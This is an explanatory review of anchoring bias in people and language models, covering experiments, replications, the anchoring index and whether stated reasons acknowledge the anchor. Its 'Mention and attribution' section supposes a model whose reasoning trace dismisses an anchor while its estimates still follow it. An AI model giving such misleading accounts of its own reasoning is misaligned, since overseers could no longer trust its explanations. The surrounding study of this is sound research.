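# Anchoring on irrelevant numbers in people and language models, and whether their stated reasons mention it

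## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency to make a numerical judgment too close to a number seen beforehand. Psychologists have documented it in general-knowledge guesses, house valuations and prison sentences. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether that number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then gave their estimate by moving up or down from it. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% for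 groups that started from 10 and 45% for groups that started from 65.

According to LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a summary of Kahneman's later book, the two psychologists had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, and participants wrote the number down before answering. Participants in the 1974 experiment were also instructed to work from the wheel's number, so part of the gap could be due to obedience. The version in Kahneman's book omits that instruction. Participants only said whether the percentage was larger or smaller than the number, and then gave their best guess. The 1974 article describes the experiment in one paragraph and doesn't report the size of the groups or the spread of their answers, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 20-point gap.

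### Irrelevant and informative anchors

An anchor is a number that a researcher tests for an effect on a later judgment, whether or not it turns out to have one. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, favour a definition of this kind because it lets a researcher identify the anchor before looking at the results.

An irrelevant anchor, such as the number on the wheel, carries no information about the answer. Chapman and Johnson cite another experiment, in which people considered a number derived from their own phone number and then estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. An informative anchor is a number that a sensible judge could treat as evidence, such as the listing price of a house. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe a 1987 experiment in which Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a ten-page booklet about a property.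 The listing price was above the property's appraised value for some agents and below it for others ($83,900 against $65,900, for example), and the agents' own valuations were higher when the listing price was higher. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, find this unsurprising because owners do not pick listing prices at random and often base them on appraisals.

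Any shift towards an irrelevant anchor is an error, whereas some shift towards an informative one may be reasonable, and showing that it went too far requires a standard for how much weight the number deserves. Chapman and Johnson give a second reason for preferring irrelevant anchors. People in ordinary conversation don't mention numbers for no reason, so a participant may assume that the experimenter's number is a hint. These experiments therefore use wheels and dice to make it clear that the number is random.

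Most anchoring experiments use a two-step procedure in which participants say whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, then give an estimate. Mussweiler and colleagues give the example of asking whether the mean winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17°C, and then what it is. The first question prompts people to treat the anchor as a possible answer, so the procedure doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted.

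Wilson and colleagues tested whether an uninformative number affects people's estimates even when nobody asks them to compare it with the answer. They called this effect basic anchoring. They open with an imaginary example in which someone writes down a friend's street address, 3459, and then guesses how many physicians practise in the community. They ask whether the guess would have been lower if the address had been 63. In one of their experiments, some people copied out five pages of numbers between 4421 and 4579 and others copied five pages of words. Everyone then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer in the next 40 years, and those who had copied numbers gave higher estimates.

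### The anchoring index

Anchoring effects measured in percentage points, miles and dollars are hard to compare. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) describes a way to put them on a common scale. A calibration group first answers the questions without any anchor. The researchers then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those answers and the high anchor at the 85th, and give these anchors to other people in the two-step procedure. Because the anchors are at the same percentiles for every question, researchers can pool results from very different questions.

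Later researchers have taken a simple ratio from this work, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, so the median estimate rose by roughly a third of a point for each extra point on the wheel. An index of 0 means the two medians were the same. An index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the number they saw. Values below 0 mean estimates moved away from the anchors, and values above 1 mean the medians were further apart than the anchors.

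The index can be used to compare questions with different units. Another question in the 1995 study asked for the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300, and people who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62, a stronger effect than in the wheel experiment. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at around 0.4 to 0.6, which would make the wheel experiment a fairly mild case.

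The index does not show whether one anchor or both moved people's estimates. Medians of 25 and 45 could occur if people would have guessed 35 without an anchor and both anchors moved them, or if they would have guessed 25 and only the anchor of 65 had an effect. Telling these cases apart requires a control group that sees no anchor.

### Why an unacknowledged influence takes two measurements

Showing that a number influenced someone who did not acknowledge it requires separate evidence that the number changed their estimate and that their own account does not mention this influence.

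A participant who saw 65 on the wheel and answered 45 may have been about to say 25 before the wheel stopped, or she may have thought 45 all along, as some people who saw no wheel surely would. To tell whether the anchor changed her answer, we would need to know what she would have said after seeing 10, and nobody can observe that. Asking her again with the other number doesn't help, because she remembers her first answer. Experimenters therefore assign people to the two anchors at random. Apart from sampling noise, the groups then differ only in the number they saw, so the anchor caused any gap between their answers beyond that noise.

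Mussweiler and colleagues describe a design that comes closer to measuring anchoring in each person. Each participant answers four questions, two with high anchors and two with low ones, and a second version of the questionnaire swaps the anchors. The researchers convert each answer into its distance from the average answer to that question, in standard deviations, and compare each person's high-anchor and low-anchor scores. Twenty participants are enough for a reliable result for the group, but two answers under each kind of anchor are too few to establish much about any one participant.

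The second measurement can take two forms. An influence report is the answer to a direct question about whether the anchor affected the estimate. When Wilson and colleagues asked this, most participants said it had not. A rationale consists of the reasons someone gives for an estimate. A rationale that omits the anchor is weaker evidence than a denial, because nobody asked about the anchor and the person may just have kept the explanation short.

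Some participants can be right that the anchor did not affect them even when the groups' estimates differ. Suppose a third of the participants copied the wheel's number and everyone else ignored it. The group averages would differ by a third of the distance between the anchors, which is about what the wheel experiment found for medians, yet two thirds of the participants could truthfully say that the number had not affected them. A better test compares the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates of only those participants who denied any influence. If their estimates still differ, and the anchor did not affect who denied being influenced, at least some of them were wrong.

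When an anchor is informative, the same two measurements support a weaker conclusion. If an estate agent's valuation follows the listing price but the agent cites only the kitchen and the neighbourhood as reasons, the explanation is incomplete, though the valuation may be fine.

### Repeated sampling from a model

Some of these obstacles don't arise with language models. The text a user or researcher gives a model is the prompt, which contains the anchor. It may also contain a debiasing instruction, a warning or request meant to reduce the anchor's effect, such as a line telling the model to ignore the number. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and sampling means drawing one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If each run starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier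 answers. A researcher can therefore ask the same model the same question a hundred times with the low anchor and a hundred times with the high one, which isn't possible with a person.

Huang and colleagues did this with 60 two-step questions. One asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They collected 100 answers per anchor from most models and counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4.

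In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured anchoring from a model's probabilities instead of sampled answers. He rewrote the wheel experiment as a prompt ("The roulette wheel landed on 10", or on 65) and recorded the probability a model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. He rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, then used them as weights to average the answers under each anchor. The shift is the difference between the two averages, and it has no sampling noise. The six models he tested, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are now small and old. He left the original wheel question out of his overall scores because the experiment is famous and may appear in the models' training text, so a model could be repeating the published result.

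Papers do not all define the anchoring index the same way. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value, so a model that moves away from the anchors scores the same as one that moves towards them, and random noise alone pushes the average above zero. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, keeps the sign but uses logarithms, which compare ratios instead of differences. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5, so the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one. An index of 1 means that the estimate given after the high anchor is also 2.25 times the estimate given after the low one.

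Jhang also presented the same numbers in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable source, to measure the difference between irrelevant and informative anchors. With the random framing, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had an average index of about 0.95, meaning it came close to repeating whatever number it was given. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low indexes. A low index is ambiguous, though, because a model can also score low by recalling the correct answer. GPT-6.1 Sol recalled enough of the true values in Jhang's preliminary screening that he dropped its anchoring results from his formal tests.

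The choice of set-up can matter as much as the choice of formula. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, crossed nine models with three kinds of standing instruction, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of the same experiment. Across these versions, the index ranged from below 0 to above 1, well outside the 0.3 to 0.6 that she takes as typical of people. She uses this to illustrate how much freedom researchers have, and does not try to settle whether models anchor. The spread is still a good reason to distrust an index reported for only one version of an experiment.

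### Mention and attribution

A model, like a person, will give a rationale when asked to explain its estimate. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is called chain-of-thought, and it was originally done by requesting the steps in the prompt. Reasoning models are trained to write such steps at length, and the text they write before the final answer is called a reasoning trace.

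A mention is any appearance of the anchor in a rationale or trace, whatever role the text gives it. An attribution is a statement there that the anchor affected the estimate. In one of Huang and colleagues' prompts, a slot machine stops on 114, and the model must then estimate the weight of a pelican in kilograms. A remark in the trace that slot machines have nothing to do with pelicans would be a mention without an attribution. If the model's estimates still move with the slot machine's number, that remark is misleading in a way that leaving the number out would not be. A statement that 114 had pushed the estimate up would be an attribution.

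Counting mentions, as Huang and colleagues did, therefore measures something different from counting attributions. When a single prompt contains both steps of the two-step procedure, the model has to consider the anchor to answer the first step, so it mentions the anchor almost automatically. In the pelican prompt, the model doesn't have to mention the slot machine, so a mention is more informative.

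An anchor may shift only some of a model's hundred sampled answers, in which case some of the reasoning traces that omit it are accurate. To check, researchers can compare the high-anchor and low-anchor answers among only the runs whose traces leave the number out, as they would for people who deny being influenced. A model may also attribute an estimate to the anchor when repeated sampling shows it would have given that estimate anyway, so researchers have to check even an admission against the measured shift.

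## Human experiments: which irrelevant numbers move estimates

The size and reliability of anchoring effects vary a great deal with the procedure, and both affect how strongly a person's denial of being influenced counts as evidence. Stating a number just before a trivia question moves people's answers almost every time researchers try it, but a number that just happens to be nearby, such as one in the name of a phone, seems to have little or no effect.

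### Anchors in trivia questions

The best test of how dependable anchoring is comes from Many Labs, a project in which dozens of research teams ran the same set of psychology experiments. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports results from 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, mostly in laboratories and mostly in the United States. Participants estimated four quantities taken from Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before each estimate, they saw a number that was clearly too high or too low.

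The teams measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within a group. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The d was 1.17 for the distance to New York, 1.79 for Chicago, 2.23 for Everest and 2.42 for the babies, and all 36 samples showed a significant effect on every question. The project did not confirm every effect it tested. Two experiments on subtle cues in the same sessions, one using a flag and the other a picture of banknotes, failed to replicate.

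The Many Labs teams dropped the first step of the two-step procedure. They gave participants the anchor as information and then asked only for the estimate. They didn't present the number as random, so a participant who didn't know the height of Everest had some reason to take it as a hint. This may be part of why the effects exceeded the 0.93 that Klein and colleagues calculated for the 1995 study, though that study also had a different design and averaged over 15 questions. Many Labs is strong evidence that a number stated before a question moves the answer, but weaker evidence that an irrelevant number does.

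Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average was 0.825 on Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If the answers followed bell curves, about 80% of people shown the high anchor would give a higher estimate than the average person shown the low one.

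Averages of this kind can be too high, because experiments that find no effect often go unpublished. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they allowed for it. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, instead collected raw data, including data from unpublished studies. Their dataset has 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people in 96 studies. Anchoring effects did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with plans registered in advance and those without.

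Results also vary a lot around the average. Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of this variation to real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. The effect was smaller or absent for incidental numbers, for random numbers and for anchors that measured something other than the quantity people were estimating. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't establish what caused the differences.

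An experiment can test such conditions more directly by assigning people to them at random. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, anchoring was weaker when the anchor was less diagnostic, meaning it told people less about the answer. It was stronger when the anchor was more extreme and when people had something else to keep in mind (cognitive load). The cognitive load result may not be reliable, because Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications with 653 people in total and found robust anchoring but no sign that load made a difference. Findings about what strengthens or weakens anchoring have generally held up less well than anchoring itself.

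### How closely the number must match the question

Even an implausible anchor can move estimates. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler in which people considered whether Einstein first visited the United States before or after a given year, then estimated the actual year. The implausible years 1215 and 1992 had as large an effect as the plausible years 1905 and 1939.

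It matters more that the anchor and the answer measure the same thing. In another experiment that Chapman and Johnson review, Kahneman and Knetsch asked Toronto residents whether they would pay a given amount, either $25 or $200, to clean up some lakes. Some residents then estimated how much the average resident would contribute, and their mean estimates were $14 after the low anchor and $36 after the high one. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their means were 24% and 29%, which Kahneman and Knetsch did not count as an anchoring effect. Sharing a unit is not enough for a strong effect. Strack and Mussweiler found that an anchor described as the Brandenburg Gate's height affected estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width, although both were in metres.

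The way people give their answers may also affect anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reports four studies with 898 people. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between fixed options.

### Numbers that nobody asks about

The basic anchoring effect that Wilson and colleagues reported depended on heavy exposure to the numbers. According to Chapman and Johnson, people who worked through five pages of calculations with large numbers gave higher estimates of future cancer cases than people who saw no anchor, but a single page made no difference. Brewer and Chapman titled their 2002 article on the subject *The fragile basic anchoring effect*. Wilson and colleagues open with the example of a street address, which gets much less attention than even one page of sums, so their own results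 give little reason to expect an effect there.

In *Incidental environmental anchors*, Critcher and Gilovich (2008) made the bolder claim that people's judgments drift towards numbers they merely come across. They reported three studies. In one, 207 people read about a new smartphone and predicted what share of its sales would be in the United States rather than Europe. The phone was called the P97 in one condition and the P17 in the other. The average prediction was 58.1% for the P97 and 51.9% for the P17, a d of 0.30, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.58, barely excluding zero.

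Klein and colleagues (2018) did not reproduce the effect in *Many Labs 2*, where they gave the phone task to a much larger sample of 6,826 people. The average predictions for sales in participants' own region were 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17, a d of 0.04 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. Critcher and Gilovich had used pen and paper in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as anchors, so 11 sites did the same. Among the 1,112 people at those sites, the average prediction was a fraction of a point lower for the P97 than for the P17.

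A test with restaurants came out the same way as the phone example. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three studies on the idea that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. According to FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, an entry in a public record of replications, they found no significant effect of incidental numbers but robust anchoring with the standard procedure. The second result makes it unlikely that careless participants or poorly chosen questions explain the first.

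### Social security numbers and dice

Shopping experiments are harder to interpret. In the best-known one, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked participants to write down the last two digits of their social security number, a US government ID number. Participants then said whether they would pay that many dollars for products such as wine and chocolate, and stated the most they would pay. Depending on the product, the fifth of participants with the highest anchors gave valuations 2.2 to 3.0 times those of the lowest fifth.

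Later studies have found weaker and less consistent effects on what people will pay or accept. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 of these studies and found a moderate effect overall. This effect may occur because some participants did not regard the digits as meaningless. When Chapman and Johnson used social security digits as anchors in a 1999 study, about a third of participants thought the digits were informative, perhaps because an experimenter had just asked them to consider the number as a price.

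Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, tried to rule out that misunderstanding in an experiment with 316 people in Amsterdam. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice while the experimenter watched, and the two rolls set a price, so a 6 followed by a 4 meant €6.40. Participants had received a bottle of wine and first said whether they would sell it at that price, which made them compare the number with the wine's value. Then they stated the lowest price they would accept. If the experimenters carried out this second decision, a computer drew another price at random, and the participant sold the wine at that price if it was at least as high as the stated minimum and kept the wine otherwise. Under this rule, people do best by stating what the bottle is worth to them.

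The dice had almost no effect. People with above-median rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with below-median rolls asked for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a regression, each extra euro on the dice went with about 2 cents more in the asking price, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 cents less to 14 cents more. This slope is roughly comparable to an anchoring index of 0.02. Even the top of the interval, 0.14, is well below the index of 0.36 for the wheel of fortune.

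Ioannidis and colleagues then compared their result with 18 earlier studies in which people made valuations with real consequences. On average, anchors that were informative, or that participants might have mistaken for informative, had a sizeable effect, while transparently random ones had none. They conclude that anchors affect valuations because people believe the number means something, and that a random number has no effect by itself. However, the transparently random group consisted only of their own experiment and a 2012 article by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis.

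There is also evidence against their interpretation. In Chapman and Johnson (1999), participants who called the number uninformative still showed significant anchoring. In one of the two experiments, people who thought it informative were more anchored than the rest, and in the other they were less anchored. The wheel of fortune was visibly random too, yet it moved estimates. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), people compared thirteen random anchors with thirteen different objects before making any estimates, and each estimate still moved towards its own anchor. These three cases involve either factual questions or digits that participants did not generate themselves. The dice also had a narrower range than social security digits. They could only produce prices up to €9.90, for wine that cost €6.00 or €7.50 in the shop, whereas two social security digits can go up to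 $99. Since more extreme anchors tend to have larger effects, the narrow range could account for some of the difference in results.

### Knowledge of the answer

Anchoring needs some uncertainty, because people who know the answer can just give it. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences in knowledge explain why the effect varied between samples, since Americans are more likely to know how far New York is from San Francisco. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question were less anchored on it.

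Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, describe the earlier evidence on whether knowledge reduces anchoring as mixed. Smith and colleagues found that Americans were less anchored on questions about the United States than on questions about India, and that the reverse was true of Indians. Mussweiler and Englich found that Germans were more anchored by prices in euros than in marks before the euro arrived, and less so several months after. But Englich found no sign that knowing about German cars protected people from anchoring when they estimated car prices. Professionals such as estate agents are also susceptible in their own field.

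Cheek and colleagues tested whether anchors affect people's estimates of what they have just done. Participants solved 22 easy arithmetic problems, and the analysis included only those who got all of them right. Those who then considered whether they had solved more or fewer than 33 problems estimated 29 on average. The average was 16 both after an anchor of 11 and without an anchor, so only the high anchor had an effect. In a similar experiment, people climbed 23 stairs and estimated 28 after an anchor of 35, 20 after an anchor of 11 and 23 without an anchor.

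This result is weaker evidence than it seems that knowledge fails to protect people from anchoring. Participants had done the sums but evidently had not counted them, since those given no anchor underestimated the number by about six. People who have experienced something don't always know a number for it, and the same may be true of professionals who know a great deal about houses or crimes but have no exact price or sentence to recall.

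### Which denials could be mistaken

The table puts some of these results on a common scale, as values of d or g, which are nearly identical in samples of this size.

| Anchor | What participants did with it | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number before a trivia question (Klein and colleagues) | Read it as information | 5,284 to 5,627 per question | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Social security digits (Ariely and colleagues) | Decided whether to buy at that price | 55 | 0.84 |
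| Price from a die (Ioannidis and colleagues) | Decided whether to sell at that price | 316 | 0.09 |
| Number in a phone's name (*Many Labs 2*) | Read it in passing | 6,826 | 0.04 |

An explicit comparison with the number is neither necessary nor sufficient for anchoring. The trivia questions in Many Labs produced anchoring without one, whereas the dice experiment included one and found no effect. Attention to the number seems closer to necessary, but the people who rolled the dice paid attention and still ignored the result. The strong cases seem to involve an uncertain answer and a number that people could take as a possible answer.

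If someone in the phone experiment had said that the name made no difference to her prediction, she would very probably have been right, and so would a wine seller who said the same about the dice. Such denials would not show whether people can detect influences on their own judgment, because there was little or no influence to detect. If someone relied on her social security number because she thought it was a hint, she misjudged its relevance, but she may have known that she was using it.

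In the standard trivia experiments, many people who deny that the anchor influenced them must be wrong, and we can use the effect size to calculate the minimum share of people affected. Suppose the answers in the high-anchor and low-anchor groups follow bell curves of equal width. At the meta-analytic average effect size of 0.825, the curves overlap by about 68%, so at most 68% of people could have given the same answer under either anchor. At least one of the anchors must have affected the other 32% or more. At the effect size of 2.23 that Many Labs found for Everest, the minimum rises to about 73%. If 90% of participants in an average experiment denied any influence, at least 22% of all participants would be mistaken. The true share could be much higher, since a small shift in everyone's answer would produce the same curves.

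Results vary so much between procedures that researchers can't use the average effect in the literature to show that their own participants are mistaken. This matters most for visibly random anchors, whose influence would be the most clearly unjustified but also tends to be weaker.

Researchers also can't easily tell which participants are mistaken about whether an anchor moved them. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait from one question to another. A person's answers to other questions are therefore a poor guide to whether an anchor moved her on this one, which makes it hard to check self-reports by first identifying who is generally prone to anchoring.

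## What people say when asked whether the number influenced them

Anchoring researchers seldom ask participants whether the number affected them. Wilson and colleagues asked this in four of their five experiments with students at the University of Virginia. Their results are the main evidence that people fail to notice an anchor's influence. In two of the four experiments, a large majority said the number had no effect on their estimate, yet these participants gave higher estimates than people who had seen no number, or fewer numbers.

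### The Virginia experiments

Study 1 tested for basic anchoring, as groundwork for the other studies, and did not include a question about influence. The experimenters presented the task to 116 students as a quiz show. Each student drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held a large range of numbers, though every numbered slip read 1,930. The control group drew slips with an instruction to skip a round. The other students compared their number with either the number of countries in the United Nations or the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time.

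Among students who said they knew little about the subject, drawing 1,930 raised estimates in both groups. The correlation was somewhat higher for those who had compared the number with the UN (0.37) than for those who had compared it with the phone book (0.25), but the difference was not reliable. Students who claimed more knowledge showed no anchoring, so they would have been right to deny any influence.

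In Study 2, 549 students received questionnaires, most with a sticky note showing an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935. Students with a number copied it down, then checked something about it, supposedly to find out which questions to answer. Depending on the group, they checked the colour of the ink, whether the number had four digits, whether it was above 100, or whether it was above 1920 or 1940. A fifth group compared it with the number of physicians in the phone book. All the students then estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. The more attention the task required, the higher the estimates were, but only the direct comparison had a large effect.

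The students who had seen a number then rated how much writing it down had influenced their answer. The nine-point scale ran from "decreased it a great deal" to "increased it a great deal", with 5 meaning no effect. Of these students, 79% chose 5. Their average estimate was 322 physicians, compared with 221 in the control group, which saw no number.

In Study 3, students copied out pages of numbers, supposedly for research on handwriting, and then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer. When asked whether the numbers had influenced them, 86% chose "no effect". Within that group, those who had copied 35 numbers over five pages gave an average estimate of 3,110, while those who had copied seven numbers on one page averaged 1,402.

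The table shows what people in all four experiments said about the number's influence on them. The comparison group saw no number in Studies 2 and 5 and copied a single page of numbers in Study 3.

| Study | Chose "no effect" | Average rating for self | Average rating for others | Correlation of own rating with estimate | Average estimate: "no effect" group against comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
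| 2 | 79% | 5.22 | 5.43 | 0.30 | 322 against 221 |
| 3 | 86% | 5.15 | 5.74 | 0.21 | 3,110 against 1,402 |
| 4, prize for another question | 5 of 22 in both prize groups | 5.75 | 5.33 | 0.31 in both prize groups | Too few people |
| 4, prize for this question | (as above) | 5.18 | 5.63 | (as above) | Too few people |
| 5 | Not stated | 5.23 | 5.53 | 0.26 | 365 against 219 |

Denials were much rarer in Study 4. The experimenters offered dinner for two to whoever answered one question most accurately, which was the question about physicians for some students and a later question about varieties of rice for the others. Only 5 of the 22 students who saw an anchor said it had no effect. Students whose prize depended on the rice question rated themselves as more influenced than other people, the only time this happened in the series.

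Wilson and colleagues speculate that a prize for accuracy made students suspect that answers are often biased. Those competing on the physicians question may then have felt that their extra effort had protected them, although the prize did not measurably weaken the anchor's effect. All 22 had also compared the number directly with the answer, unlike most students in Study 2, so they had a more obvious reason to suspect an influence.

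At least one of the 17 people who reported an effect must have said that the number lowered their estimate, because the averages could not have been as low as 5.75 and 5.18 if all 17 had circled 6 or higher. The anchor, about 1,930, raised estimates on average, so anyone who said it lowered theirs was wrong about the direction, or at least differed from the group.

In Study 5, most of the students who saw an anchor also received a warning about anchoring. The warnings did not eliminate the effect or detectably change how much influence students reported on their own answers, but they did change students' ratings of its influence on other people. The average rating for others was 4.92 among students who had been told, wrongly, that large numbers lower people's estimates, and 6.06 among students who received a correct warning after giving their first estimate. The students evidently believed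 what they read about people in general but did not apply it to themselves.

The article does not report how many people in Study 5 chose "no effect", but its printed degrees of freedom, if correct, imply about 154 of 367 (42%). Most people denied that the number influenced them in Studies 2 and 3, but not in Study 4 and possibly not in Study 5.

In every group except the one competing on the rice question, people thought the number had influenced others more than themselves. Psychologists call this kind of gap the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites examples of it in children, and in forensic experts who see bias as a problem mainly in other forensic experts. Where the gap appeared in the anchoring experiments, it was small, between about 0.2 and 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. It suggests an error, because each participant is one of the "others" for everyone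 else, so the two averages should match. But the error could be that people overestimated the number's effect on others.

### How many of the denials were wrong

The students in Study 2 who chose "no effect" gave estimates that averaged 101 higher than the control group's. The number may have raised every one of their estimates by 101, which would make all the denials wrong. Or it may have raised a quarter of the estimates by 404 and left the rest alone, since 0.25 × 404 = 101, and then three quarters of the denials would be true. A shift of 404 is plausible, because it would take someone from 221 to 625, still well below the number on the note.

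The share of mistaken denials could in principle be even smaller. The average would rise by 101 if only about 6% of the students repeated the number on the note. However, Wilson and colleagues ran their significance tests on the logarithms of the estimates, which reduces the effect of a few very high answers, so such a small group probably would not have produced such a clear result.

The overlap calculation used for the trivia experiments also gives a rough minimum for the share of deniers the number affected. The test compared around 340 deniers with about 75 controls, and its result corresponds to a d of about 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. If both sets of logarithms follow bell curves of equal width, the number must have affected at least 15% of the deniers, and it could have affected all of them.

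The deniers also came from all five anchor groups, and students who compared the number directly with the answer were much more anchored than the rest. If those students made up a fifth of the deniers, they could account for much of the gap, and the students who had only checked the colour of the ink could have been right that the number didn't influence them. Later failures to reproduce basic anchoring make this more plausible. Readers can't check it because Wilson and colleagues don't give the deniers' average for each group.

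Study 5 is more informative because everyone who saw an anchor compared it with the number of physicians. Those who denied being influenced still gave estimates that averaged 146 more than the control group's. This is good evidence that the standard two-step procedure influences some people who deny it, though again it does not show how many.

### The trouble with picking out the deniers

Random assignment makes the anchored group and the control group comparable, but the people who denied being influenced are only part of the anchored group, and they selected themselves after seeing the number. In Studies 2 and 5, the control group had no anchor to report on, so the comparison is between these self-selected people and a control group that was not filtered in the same way.

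Excluding people who reported an influence probably worked against Wilson and colleagues' conclusion. People with higher estimates tended to report more influence, so the exclusion would mostly remove high estimates. If the anchor had no effect, the remaining people, who denied any influence, should have given lower estimates than the control group, but they gave higher ones. In Study 5, these deniers averaged 365, well below the averages the article gives for four of the warned groups, which ranged from 487 to 641. Either the deniers were less anchored than other people, or people with low answers saw less reason to think the number had affected them.

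The comparison in Study 3 is somewhat fairer, because people in both groups had copied numbers and said that the copying had no effect. Excluding people who reported an effect could still have removed different kinds of people from each group, since those who copied five pages of numbers might have been more likely to suspect an influence than those who copied one page.

In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) objects more generally to studies that pick out "unaware" participants after the fact. Any measure of awareness contains some error, so a person with a low score may have been more aware than the score suggests. Shanks illustrates this problem with 200 simulated participants. Each has a score for how much a stimulus affected performance, averaging about 100, and a score for awareness, averaging a little above zero. The two scores correlate at 0.28, close to the 0.30 that Wilson and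 colleagues found between estimates and reported influence in Study 2. The participants with awareness scores of zero or less still have an average performance score of 64.

Shanks argues that regression to the mean produces this pattern automatically, though a researcher who saw it in real data might conclude that the stimulus works unconsciously. People who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly correlated with it, so a group with unusually low awareness scores will not have equally low performance scores. He concludes that the method can't support claims about unconscious processes, at least without a correction.

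Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, used their own simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated the distortion. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* (2022) replied by defending the criticism. For anchoring, Shanks's criticism weakens the claim that people who denied the influence were unaware of it more than the claim that some denials were false, since a student who half suspected an influence but circled 5 still gave a wrong answer.

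But a circled 5 may not always have been a firm denial. The scale combined the direction of the effect with its size, so someone who suspected a very slight effect might have chosen 5 as the closest option. People who had no idea may also have chosen it because it was in the middle. In Study 2, those who did not choose 5 averaged about 6, so the difference between admitting an influence and denying it was often small.

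The answers are also hard to interpret because the question asked about the effect of writing down the identification number. A student in the comparison group could truthfully have circled 5 if she thought that comparing the number with the answer had influenced her but that copying it had not. A better questionnaire would ask separately whether seeing the number, copying it and comparing it had any effect, and would let people say that they didn't know.

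### Admissions as guesses

The correlation between people's estimates and the influence they reported may reflect partial insight, but Wilson and colleagues point out that it would also appear if people had no insight. With partial insight, people whose estimates the anchor raised more could sense this and report more influence. Without insight, they could still infer the influence from their answers. A student who estimates 900 physicians and remembers writing down 1,931 may conclude that the number raised her answer. An observer could conclude the same, and both could be wrong, because she might have said 900 anyway.

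Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people who explain their own judgments usually have no memory of the mental process to consult. Instead, people consider whether the supposed cause could plausibly produce such a response. They report an influence if it seems plausible and deny one if it doesn't, so their reports are accurate when the real cause is also plausible.

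One of their examples is an unpublished anchoring experiment by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky. Sixty students guessed how the average University of Michigan student would behave in three psychology experiments, and some of them first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had behaved. This anchor had a huge effect on some guesses and none on others, but students reported relying on it moderately for all of them.

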